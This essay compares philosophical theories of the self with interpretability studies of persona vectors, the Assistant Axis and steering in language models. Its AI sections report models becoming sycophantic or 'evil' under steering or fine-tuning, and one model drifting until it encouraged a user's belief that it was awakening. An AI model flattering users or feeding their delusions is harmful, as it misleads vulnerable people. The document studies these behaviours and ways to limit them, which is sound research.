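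Transparency comes in degrees. We experience our hands as simply there, but we can usually tell that we are constructing a line of reasoning. An emotion can be transparent at one time and not at another. Someone who trusts a friend may feel they just know the friend is reliable, and realize only after a betrayal that this was their own view, and a mistaken one. Metzinger predicts that if the entire self-model lost its transparency, the sense of being a self would disappear.

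Dennett thinks asking which neurons are the self is like asking which atom is an object's centre of gravity. Metzinger agrees that nothing realizes a self, but holds that a complex pattern of brain activity realizes the self-model, so neuroscientists can look for that pattern. He thinks constant input from the body, including signals from the organs of balance and the upper brainstem, anchors the self-model. He admitted in 2005 that little was known about the self-model's basis in the brain.

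The gap between them is narrower than this suggests. *Embodied Narratives* (Menary, 2008) quotes a later passage in which Dennett describes a brain structure that gathers information about oneself, much as other structures keep track of Boston or ice cream. Dennett insists that this structure only represents a self, but something in the brain would still have to realize that representation.

### Can a story make itself true?

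In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) argues that our life stories influence what we do. If they only reported what other brain processes had already decided, they would have no more influence than the smoke from an engine, to use a comparison from Ismael (2006). Dennett had imagined a robot that tells the story of its own life under the name Gilbert, and Velleman points out that such a robot could also act on its story. Suppose it has reasons both to go to the library and to fetch new batteries. If it announces that it is going to the library, its tendency to keep its story accurate could be enough to make it go. People do the same when they say "I'm going home" to make themselves leave the office.

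The central character is then both invented and real, because the story helps to control the behaviour it describes. Velleman cites a 1987 study in which people were more likely to vote if researchers had asked them to predict whether they would. A larger 2003 experiment by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich found no such effect. People do keep some promises because they made them, so the argument doesn't depend on the voting studies, but how much ordinary behaviour works this way is unclear. Menary notes that an experienced driver changes gear without following any narrative, and that children act and feel for years before they can tell a story about themselves.

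In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson (2004) doubts that everyone has such a story. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future, and Episodic if they don't. He counts himself as Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing up at him, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now. He suspects that this difference between people is largely genetic, which would make it like a trait.

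Strawson's evidence is his own experience and his reading of writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf. *Spectator to One's Own Life* objects to this reliance on self-report and argues that an Episodic life would probably be psychologically fragmented. Lukić (2024) accepts Strawson's point for only a very small number of people. But even a few healthy Episodic people would show that someone can have a self without a long life story.

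### Two selves, or eight aspects

Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, distinguishes two kinds of self that these theories tend to conflate. The *minimal self* is the immediate sense of being the subject of an experience, with no past or future. The *narrative self* is the person with a past and a future who appears in the stories we tell about ourselves. Strawson could have little narrative self and still have a minimal one.

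Gallagher divides the minimal self further, into a sense of ownership (I am the one moving) and a sense of agency (I am the one causing the movement). If someone pushes you, you have ownership without agency. Some people with schizophrenia report thoughts that occur in their own minds but seem to come from someone else. Gallagher draws on Christopher Frith's theory that the brain compares a copy of each command with what the person intended. When this comparison fails, the person still experiences the movement or thought as their own but doesn't feel that they caused it.

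The minimal self is a good candidate for locating in the brain, because it depends on fairly specific mechanisms. Gallagher doesn't rule out locating the narrative self either, and he expects studies of memory loss to help identify the mechanisms it depends on. Dennett's point still applies to the character in the story, but not to the processes that produce the story.

Gallagher (2013), in *A Pattern Theory of Self*, lists eight aspects of a self, including the body, emotions, relationships, stories and possessions. He suggests that a self is a pattern of such aspects and that no single one may be necessary. The midline brain regions that respond when people judge themselves could then correspond to only some of these aspects.

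### What the brain should look like on each view

| View | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Dennett | Many processes that produce a life story, and no part that is the self |
| Metzinger | A process that represents the whole organism, tied to signals from the body |
| Velleman | A description of oneself that changes behaviour when it changes |
| Strawson | Large differences between healthy people in how they relate to their own past |
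| Gallagher | Separate aspects of the self that can fail one at a time |

The findings on brain damage and stimulation fit Gallagher's view best. Stimulation near the precuneus disturbed only the bodily self, J.S. lost some knowledge of his own traits but apparently not the sense of being a subject, and the man with severe amnesia still recognized his own actions. These are only a few patients, but their cases would be hard to explain if the self were indivisible.

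The amnesic man is also hard for narrative theories to explain, because he kept a stable idea of his own character after losing much of the memory he would need to tell his life story. Dennett and Velleman could reply that a few general beliefs, such as "I'm a patient man", are enough of a story. That would make their theories easier to defend but less interesting, because a short list of traits would then count as a life story.

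The scans are consistent with Dennett's view but give it little support, because he and almost everyone else would expect the medial prefrontal cortex to contribute to self-judgment as well as to other tasks. Velleman's view makes a riskier prediction, that people who lose track of their own traits should begin to act less consistently. J.S. may have done so, but his injury could have caused both problems separately.

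Ego dissolution seems to favour Metzinger, because it suggests that the brain can stop producing the sense of being someone while experience continues. But he points out that such reports are problematic, because someone who says "I had no self" is describing the episode as part of their own past. The drug studies show that the sense of self can fade, but they don't test his explanation that it fades because people begin to experience their self-model as a model. To test that, researchers would have to measure this loss of transparency separately from the loss of self and see whether the loss of transparency comes first.

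## What have researchers found when they look for character inside language models?

Researchers who study the human brain have trouble showing whether a trait has an inner cause, partly because nobody can adjust a suspected cause and see whether the trait changes. With a language model, researchers can record every activation exactly and change any of them while the model runs. They can also have the same model answer the same question once as a flatterer and once as a plain speaker. This compares the model with itself, just as asking what makes Ann anxious now compares Ann with herself at other times.

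### How to extract a direction

Most of this research builds on the method Anthropic used to find its persona vectors. Researchers name a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and describe it in a sentence or two. A language model uses the description to write instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions that can be answered with or without showing it. The model under study then answers each question under both kinds of instruction.

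Another language model, called the judge, then scores the answers, and researchers discard those that don't follow the instruction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, giving 100 answers per trait. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait and for whether it made sense.

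Finally, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the text of the answers, separately for each kind of answer, and subtract:

**v** = **h̄**⁺ − **h̄**⁻,

where **h̄**⁺ is the average state for answers that show the trait and **h̄**⁻ the average for answers that avoid it.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and its average state was (5, 3) when it flattered and (2, −1) when it didn't. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). If a new answer has the state (4, 2), its projection (how far it lies along the direction) is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. Flattering answers average 5.4 on this scale and plain ones 0.4, so the new answer looks fairly flattering. Steering with a strength of 2 would move its state to (5.2, 3.6) and its projection to 6.0.

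The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If flattering answers are also longer and more cheerful, the direction will partly reflect length and cheerfulness. Classifiers that separate thoughts about oneself from thoughts about others have the same weakness.

### What the directions predict and change

Anthropic concentrated on three traits: "evil", sycophancy, and a tendency to make things up. The researchers gave models system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Projections onto the trait's direction, measured before the model wrote any of its answer, were higher when the answer went on to show the trait. Some of this difference may only reflect the prompt's request for the trait.

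As a harder test, the researchers tried to predict the effects of training. They took real conversations from a public collection and scored each by how strongly it would push a model along a persona direction. They then fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on the highest-scoring conversations, the lowest-scoring ones, or a random selection. Models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random group, and models trained on the low group usually showed less. This held even after a judge had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. The remaining conversations included requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and vague questions, which tended to lead models to make things up.

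Steering showed that the directions can also cause behaviour. When the researchers added the sycophancy direction, the model flattered the user, and adding either of the other two directions produced the matching trait. Fine-tuning can produce the same traits by accident. In one case, training models on wrong answers to maths problems made them more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up.

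Subtracting the direction after fine-tuning made models less capable, so the researchers also tried adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. If the added direction already pushes the model towards flattery, training builds less of that push into the model itself, and the researchers can stop adding the direction once training ends. This method limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

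These results are good evidence that persona directions pass at least part of the test of control. No intervention on the human brain has changed a chosen trait so selectively. But strong steering also has harmful effects beyond the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that models steered while playing strategic games gave less coherent answers at extreme strengths.

### Where the default character sits

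Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They asked where the helpful assistant that users normally meet lies among all the characters a model can play. They used three open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (The final number is the model's size in billions of weights, the numbers it learns in training.)

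The researchers used another model to help list 275 roles, including ordinary ones such as an editor or a gamer and stranger ones such as a ghost, an oracle or a hive. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers into those where the model fully became the character, those where it still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's qualities, and those where it didn't play the role. The researchers averaged the activations separately for each of the first two groups, so one role could produce two points in activation space.

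They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these directions were enough to account for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, although each model has thousands of activations per layer.

The first component had figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it seemed to run from informal roles to systematic ones.

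The researchers then placed the default assistant on each component, on a scale where the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The assistant was extreme on the first component, only 0.03 from the nearest end. It was fairly ordinary on the nine others they checked, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 (the midpoint) from the nearest end.

This may partly result from how the researchers collected the points. Their analysis mixed answers in which the model fully took on a character with answers in which it still called itself an AI, so a component that separates the two is not very surprising. Every role instruction also pulls the model away from its default, which should leave the default near one end. But the collection method doesn't explain why reviewers and consultants are close to the assistant while ghosts are far from it, or why the order is so similar in models from three companies.

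Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average state of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that are the same, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.)

Steering along the axis changed who the model claimed to be. In one test, the researchers told models to act as professionals such as economists or debuggers, then asked for their names or where they came from. Without steering, Qwen said it was a language model developed in China. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a mystical, theatrical style.

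### Character before assistant training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers teach it to respond as a helpful assistant. Much of what the persona directions pick out is already in the model before post-training.

Lu and colleagues took the axis from models trained as assistants and used it to steer two models that had only been through pretraining. They had these models complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about being a therapist or consultant and fewer about having a religious calling. The completions also included friendlier and kinder self-descriptions. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on the helpful people who appear in ordinary text, with facts such as being an AI added later.

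Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona directions first appear, using versions of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo 3 that its developers had saved during pretraining. These early models can't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who for example "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They could extract working directions after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Before that, the models couldn't write well enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed earlier.

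Directions from this early stage could still steer the finished assistant, although they had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions from the end of pretraining. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with 4,000 coordinates typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. The traits also developed at different rates. The direction for evil soon reached full strength, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

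The results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus 8B. The main exception was that directions for the evil trait taken from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. So post-training sometimes does more than strengthen or weaken an existing trait.

### Drifting away from the assistant

Post-training puts the model near one end of the Assistant Axis but doesn't keep it there. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own inner life. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three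 models played the user.

In one conversation, the user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen was cautious at first, but eventually told the user that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with a floor on the projection. Whenever a state's projection fell below the floor, they added just enough of the axis to bring it back. With the floor in place, Qwen responded more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. The models' scores on four tests, including maths and emotional intelligence, stayed about the same.

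The language model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, though the user's messages also depend on how the conversation has gone. A statistical model given only the user's latest message could explain 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the one before. The word "drift" is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests that the language model slides gradually under its own momentum.

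This complicates the test of stability. If an assistant always leaves its usual character when someone confides in it, its state varies but its habit is consistent, like that of a person who is calm at work and anxious at parties. We can't tell from these experiments how consistent the habit is with real people, who may write quite differently from a language model playing a user.

### Whose character does the map describe?

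If a model has directions for many traits, we can compare how they are arranged with how people arrange traits. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-weight model Qwen 2.5 with ratings of fictional characters by more than three million volunteers in an online quiz. Each rating placed a character, such as Severus Snape from *Harry Potter*, on a scale between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave.

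The researchers calculated how strongly people's ratings on each pair of scales correlated across 2,000 characters. For example, if characters whom people consider kind also tend to be considered forgiving, those two scales correlate strongly. The researchers also extracted a direction in the model for each scale and calculated how similar each pair of directions was. Across the 73,920 pairs formed by the 385 usable scales, the human correlations and the model similarities correlated at 0.77.

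This is a strong result, and near-synonyms don't account for it, because the correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs that people treat as almost interchangeable. The instructions also named well-known characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", so the model could have drawn on what fans write about them. In a comparison on 220 scales, leaving out the names reduced the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, so the names help but aren't essential. Agreement was worst on scales that hardly describe personality, such as Coke versus Pepsi.

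Two components accounted for 59 per cent of the variation among the model's directions. The first ran from ignorant and lazy to knowledgeable and diligent, and the second from cold and cruel to warm and kind. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people's impressions of each other vary along much the same two axes, now usually called competence and warmth.

But the human data record what readers and viewers think of fictional characters such as Snape, who have no brains to measure. The data don't measure the volunteers' own personalities. The match therefore shows that the model organizes traits much as an audience does, but not that its own tendencies are organized like a person's.

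In a second test, Geng and colleagues gave the model lines spoken by 256 characters they hadn't used to extract the directions, without asking it to play anyone. They then projected its activations onto all 385 directions. The resulting profiles correlated with the human ratings at a median of 0.33. The directions therefore respond even to characters whose lines the model only reads, which makes its resemblance to a reader clearer. In about 5 per cent of cases the correlation was negative, typically because a character talks differently from how he behaves. Aladdin's clever talk, for example, made him look studious and disciplined.

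So a persona direction may have more in common with the brain's pattern for an imagined person than with whatever makes someone anxious. Similarly, a novelist's knowledge of what cunning people do shapes how she writes a cunning character without making her cunning. The experiment with Alex also suggests this, because directions that came from stories about a harmful man later changed the assistant's own behavior.

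The comparison with a reader is incomplete, though, because a reader only forms an impression, while a model uses its activations to write the next word. When it writes as the assistant, the same directions that could describe a villain help determine how the assistant treats a real user. To the user, that looks a lot like having the trait. Geng and colleagues didn't steer with their directions, so their study doesn't show that the model uses all of them when it writes. The steering experiments show such use for only a much smaller number of traits.

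### Traits that won't move

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether steering can adjust every trait, as Anthropic's experiments might suggest. They used 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points, steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10, and intractable if it started low and steering barely changed it.

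| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| How a therapist behaves (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| How a primary teacher behaves (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Completing tasks for a user (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The researchers have no evil direction for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused, when instructed, to write the evil answers needed for the subtraction. The general traits include the Big Five. Zeng and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b resisted personality changes that were easy to make in Qwen.

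Steering worked best for exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole. Most of the natural traits were ones that developers want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged 7 of the 17 therapist traits desirable. Six of those 7 were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable traits were.

The natural traits may still be changeable. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, so it will count as natural however good its direction is. Researchers would have to subtract the direction and see whether the score falls to find out if they can control such a trait, and Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically. They also didn't compare their directions with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

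Directions for different traits can also interfere with each other. In Qwen, Zeng and colleagues tested every pair of the 19 general traits by adding both directions at once. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits were clearly weaker than when the researchers steered for each alone. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the directions for different traits can be correlated, so steering for one trait may partly change another.

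A direction that works on average can still fail in many individual cases. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, using questions with two possible answers. Steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of cases, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

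Much of this depends on whether the differences between contrasting examples point in similar directions. Each pair of examples gives one difference, and the steering direction is the average of them all. Differences that point in various directions partly cancel. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and for the hardest, more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering direction is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction.

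### Can different directions do the same thing?

A trait may have more than one persona vector. Braun extracted directions for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, and their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven kinds worked about equally well on average. Some of the difference arises because Braun recorded activations at different moments for different kinds of prompt, for example just before or just after the model gave its answer. Braun suggests that each direction is a different straight-line approximation to something curved.

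Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that measuring only a model's output cannot show which of two directions is the "real" one if both have the same effect. Pushing the activations by a small vector **v** changes the output by roughly **Jv**, where **J** is a table of how sensitive each output is to each activation. If some other direction **u** has no effect, so that **Ju** = 0, then **v** and **v** + **u** change the output equally. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two activations, pushing by (1, 0) or by (1, 5) has the same effect.

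The mathematics is correct, but its practical importance is less clear. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. The trait scores from automatic classifiers barely changed, differing on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. But the added directions did change what the model was likely to write. When they were as long as the steering vector, they shifted the model's scores for the next word by from about half as much as steering did to slightly more than steering did.

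Weak steering could also explain part of the similarity, because the main tables compare one kind of steering with another rather than with an unsteered model. In one case, two directions for positive sentiment were largely opposed (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but still had similar effects. If the first made the text much more positive, we would expect the second to make it less positive.

The argument is a less serious problem for the test of location than Braun's results are. In the two-activation example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) share the part that affects the output, and that part is definite. Braun's results include directions that are almost perpendicular, which share very little. Either a model can produce the same behaviour in several ways, or it has one way that a straight direction is too simple to describe.

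### Situations, prompts and judges

The situationist objection to broad human traits has a counterpart for models. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons (single units inside a layer) in two 8-billion-weight models. For each of 30 conversation topics, they looked for neurons that were active at least 10 percentage points more often when the model played one end of a Big Five trait than when it played the other.

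The neurons they found depended on the topic. On a map of the results, two topics within one trait could be as far apart as two different traits. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the comparison uses the most distant topics and the map reduces many dimensions to a few. But related topics were close together, so the variation isn't just noise. If extraversion at work and extraversion among friends involve partly different neurons, a single direction for extraversion is an average of the two, much as a person's trait can be an average of their states.

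The examples also affect which version of a trait a direction captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate evil directions from character descriptions, dialogue and narrated stories. All three directions made a model's answers more evil, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, but the texts emphasized different aspects of evil.

There is also some evidence of robustness. *PERSONA* (2026) found that directions worked well in an 8-billion-weight Llama model regardless of which language model had written the contrasting prompts. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model given a personality through instructions with one that had acquired it through fine-tuning, and found a cosine similarity above 0.90 between their internal states. However, the two models were answering the same questions, so their internal states would have had much in common anyway.

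Nearly all of these studies use a language model as the judge, both to choose the examples and to measure the result. If the judge labels politeness as flattery, the resulting direction will conflate the two, and steering will still appear to succeed. Limited checks against human ratings are reassuring. In the study by Geng and colleagues, the judge agreed with human raters on 73 per cent of answers, nearly as often as the raters agreed with each other (76 per cent). Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge, so in half of their audit the model was grading its own answers. They compared its scores with another judge's on three traits in a third model and found similar patterns, but this doesn't rule out a bias towards its own answers.

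### Small models and large ones

Most published persona directions come from open-weight models that are much smaller than today's leading systems, because outside researchers can't read or change the activations of private models. Anthropic's own paper used models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The largest model in the Assistant Axis work had 70 billion. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a Llama model of that size as at least 20 times smaller than frontier systems.

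Lu and colleagues also didn't study models reasoning at length before answering, as many newer systems do. Qwen can do this, but the researchers switched it off. None of the three models had the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each fragment of text. The Assistant Axis was similar in three models of different sizes from different companies, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. We have less reason to expect the details to hold there, since even these three models differed in their second and third components, and the two models in the audit by Zeng and colleagues differed considerably in which general traits could be shifted.

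## Does sharing one network make an AI character easier to locate than a human one?

Every downloaded copy of a model that Lu and colleagues studied has the same weights, so a persona direction found in one copy has the same coordinates in all the others. Human brains have no such copies, and two people with the same trait may produce it in different ways. If so, researchers could scan thousands of people and find almost nothing, even though each person's brain had a basis for the trait.

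### Different structures, same result

Biologists call this degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts or systems to perform the same function. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it occurs at almost every level of biology. The genetic code is the standard example, since several three-letter stretches of DNA can specify the same building block of a protein. Degeneracy differs from having a spare tyre, which is a second copy of the same part. It is more like taking the train to work when the car breaks down.

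In crabs and lobsters, for example, a handful of neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of this circuit by Eve Marder's group. The models have completely different synapses and ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms in and out of a cell), yet they fire in the same pattern. In recordings from real animals, circuits that differ in structure also produce the same rhythm.

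People seem to read equally well with different patterns of brain activity. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes an fMRI study by Kherif and colleagues in which a large group read words aloud. Everyone used the motor cortex and a region that recognizes words, but elsewhere, especially in the frontal lobes, their activity fell into four patterns. The four groups did equally well on a range of reading and verbal tests. Similarly, *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites a study in which native speakers of Chinese and English did simple sums equally well with markedly different brain activity.

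Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why the usual methods miss this. Suppose a woman can read using either of two brain systems, A and B. If both are active when she reads, a scan will make them look like two parts of one system. If a stroke destroys A, she will go on reading with B, and her doctors may conclude that A has nothing to do with reading. To discover that B is enough by itself, researchers would have to scan her reading after the stroke. Price and Friston recommend alternating between scans and studies of patients in this way. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* concludes that there may be no brain area both necessary and sufficient for a given behaviour.

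### How degeneracy could hide a trait

Suppose everyone has the same ten brain circuits, which vary independently in strength. Each person's anxiety depends entirely on one of the ten, and a tenth of the population relies on each. Across the population, the strength of any one circuit will correlate with anxiety at only 0.1, because it matters to only one person in ten. The best possible prediction from all ten circuits is their average, which explains 10 per cent of the differences in anxiety between people. With 50 circuits, the correlation falls to 0.02 and the share explained falls to 2 per cent, about the share Dubois and colleagues explained for openness. Scanning more people wouldn't help much, because we still wouldn't know which circuit each person relies on.

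This differs from the earlier suggestion that a trait depends on a thousand small features. If all those features add to the trait in everyone, a model trained on enough people with good enough measurements will predict it almost perfectly. Under degeneracy, accuracy levels off early. But it also levels off if the scans are noisy or can't detect the relevant features, so we can't tell from existing predictions which account is right.

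There is little direct evidence for degeneracy in personality traits. Reading and arithmetic are tasks, for which people can choose different strategies. *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* mentions emerging work suggesting that different brain pathologies can underlie a single clinical condition, which is closer than a task to a trait such as neuroticism. However, the classifier that Açıl and colleagues trained on 21 people could recognize self-judgment in most of the people it was tested on, so not everything about the self varies from brain to brain.

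### The average brain and the average person

Brains also differ in layout. *Functional connectivity heterogeneity and consequences for clinical and cognitive prediction* (Mattoni, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that scanned individuals intensively and found that nearly everyone's networks depart from the standard map. Mattoni and colleagues tested how well a group average describes individuals, using resting scans of American children aged 11 and 12. The average was a poor match for every child when they compared connectivity region by region, but a good match for most children when they compared only the average connectivity within and between whole networks.

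Some of the mismatch between regions is probably noise, which averaging over a network removes. A different layout also isn't necessarily degeneracy, since the same network could do the same job a centimetre further back. And mental health was not hardest to predict in the children who least resembled the average, although the researchers had expected it to be and did find that effect for a test of processing speed. The children reported few mental health problems, so there wasn't much to predict, but the result is still a reason not to blame every weak correlation on individual differences in wiring.

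In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured how far group statistics can misdescribe a person. They used six data sets, five on moods and symptoms and one on heart rate, with dozens or hundreds of measurements per person. This let them calculate each correlation both across people at a single moment and within each person over time.

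In one data set of 78 people, depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people but at an average of 0.47 within a person. Part of this gap may arise because the sample mixed healthy people with patients, who tend to be high on both. Fear and avoidance correlated at 0.46 across people and 0.23 within a person. For a few people the correlation was negative, and Lundh points out that they seemed more likely to approach things when they were afraid.

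The main result is that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between group samples, but that ratio is a bit misleading. The group samples contained the same people at different moments, so they differed mostly by chance, and bigger samples would have raised the ratio even if individuals differed no more. The spread between individuals is better evidence. For the correlation between mood and loss of pleasure, it was 0.23, while chance alone would give about 0.07 with 130 reports per person, so people did differ. Still, the average person matched the group in four of the nine comparisons, and none of the data came from brains.

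### What copies of a model share

Lu and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis once for each model and then used it to follow hundreds of separate conversations. They didn't have to find it again for each conversation, because all of a model's conversations ran on the same weights. Copies of a model differ only in their context, the text that each has received and written so far.

The same direction can have different effects in different contexts. Braun's steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of cases. But a researcher who finds a direction in one copy of the network still knows where to look for it in all the others.

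Passing the test of sameness this way shows little, though, because two copies of a model talking to different users are more like one person on two different days than like two people. A person's brain is also much the same from one day to the next. The fair comparison with a human population is a population of separately trained models.

Separately trained models don't share coordinates. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes two models settle on the same order of activations. If we shuffled the order of any model's activations and rearranged its weights to match, it would give exactly the same answers, which is an example of degeneracy. But a direction taken from the original model would push the wrong activations in the shuffled one.

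Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing how the roles were arranged in each model. The first component was closely similar in all three models. The second had a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but Gemma's correlation with them was below 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama fell to 0.56, and Gemma had almost nothing in common with either. The default assistants also had somewhat different characters. The traits closest to Gemma's included calm and methodical, Qwen's included pensive and educational, and Llama's included strategic and diplomatic.

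Models therefore look somewhat like the children's brains, broadly alike but different in detail. Even the agreement on the first component may arise simply because the three models learned from similar kinds of text and played the same roles. Almost any reader of that text would say that a reviewer is more like an assistant than a ghost is.

### An actor in a scanner

To find a persona direction in a person, researchers would have to scan someone's brain while they played contrasting characters, subtract one pattern of activity from the other, and then shift the brain's activity along the difference. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019) came closest to the first half of this procedure in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, which they describe as the first brain-imaging study of dramatic acting.

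Researchers recruited 15 young Canadian actors trained in method acting, in which actors try to think and feel as the character would. The men prepared to be Romeo and the women Juliet, as they are in the balcony scene. In the scanner, they read questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" and silently made up answers. They answered as themselves in one scan, as their character in another, for a close friend in a third, and as themselves but in a British accent in a fourth. Afterwards, they rated how much they had been in character, averaging 7.5 out of 10.

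Activity in much of the medial prefrontal cortex was lower when the actors answered as Romeo or Juliet than when they answered as themselves. Activity was higher in only two areas, the back of the precuneus and a region near the right temporoparietal junction. Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self", and that the increased precuneus activity reflects the divided attention of someone who has to be two people at once.

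The accent scan makes the first suggestion doubtful. Speaking in a British accent without changing identity also lowered activity in similar areas, though less strongly. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that changing one's voice is already a step away from oneself. A more ordinary explanation is that acting and putting on an accent both take effort, and these areas belong largely to the default mode network, which becomes less active during most demanding tasks. The actors also had to invent Juliet's opinions but already knew their own. The precuneus result is more specific, because it appeared when the researchers compared acting with each of the other three conditions.

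The baseline is also a problem. The researchers measured activity relative to the rests between questions, but in the acting scan they had told the actors to stay in character during those rests. Any brain activity that continuously kept up the role would therefore cancel out, and that is the activity most like a persona direction.

Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, describes a later experiment in which actors wore light-based brain sensors while rehearsing *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Parts of the left frontal lobe responded less to the actor's own name during acting than during control tasks. This is consistent with acting suppressing the sense of self, but people absorbed in a rehearsal may simply notice less. A team that includes Brown is now repeating the *Romeo and Juliet* study.

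Researchers could copy the AI method more closely in humans for a single trait. Each question in the acting study took 36 seconds, including rest, so one actor could give 100 answers with a trait and 100 without it in two hours. To map roles, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers for each of 275 roles. Collecting that many from an actor would take 3,300 hours in the scanner and cost around $3.3 million. The actor would also remember earlier questions, which is why Brown and colleagues had to write different ones for each scan. A model can answer the same question 1,200 times with no memory of the last attempt.

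The second half, pushing brain activity along the difference, isn't possible with any of the stimulation methods described earlier. It requires producing more activity in one small cube of tissue and less in the next, which an electrode several centimetres wide can't do.

### A population of models

AI research would have the same problem as personality neuroscience if researchers trained many models separately, scored each for flattery, and correlated the scores with some internal measure. Lu and colleagues compared three models, and with three data points a correlation has to reach about 0.997 to be significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take 783 models, just as it takes 783 people. Anthropic's fine-tuning experiments did compare models with different weights, but those models all started from the same one, so they resemble one person after different courses of training.

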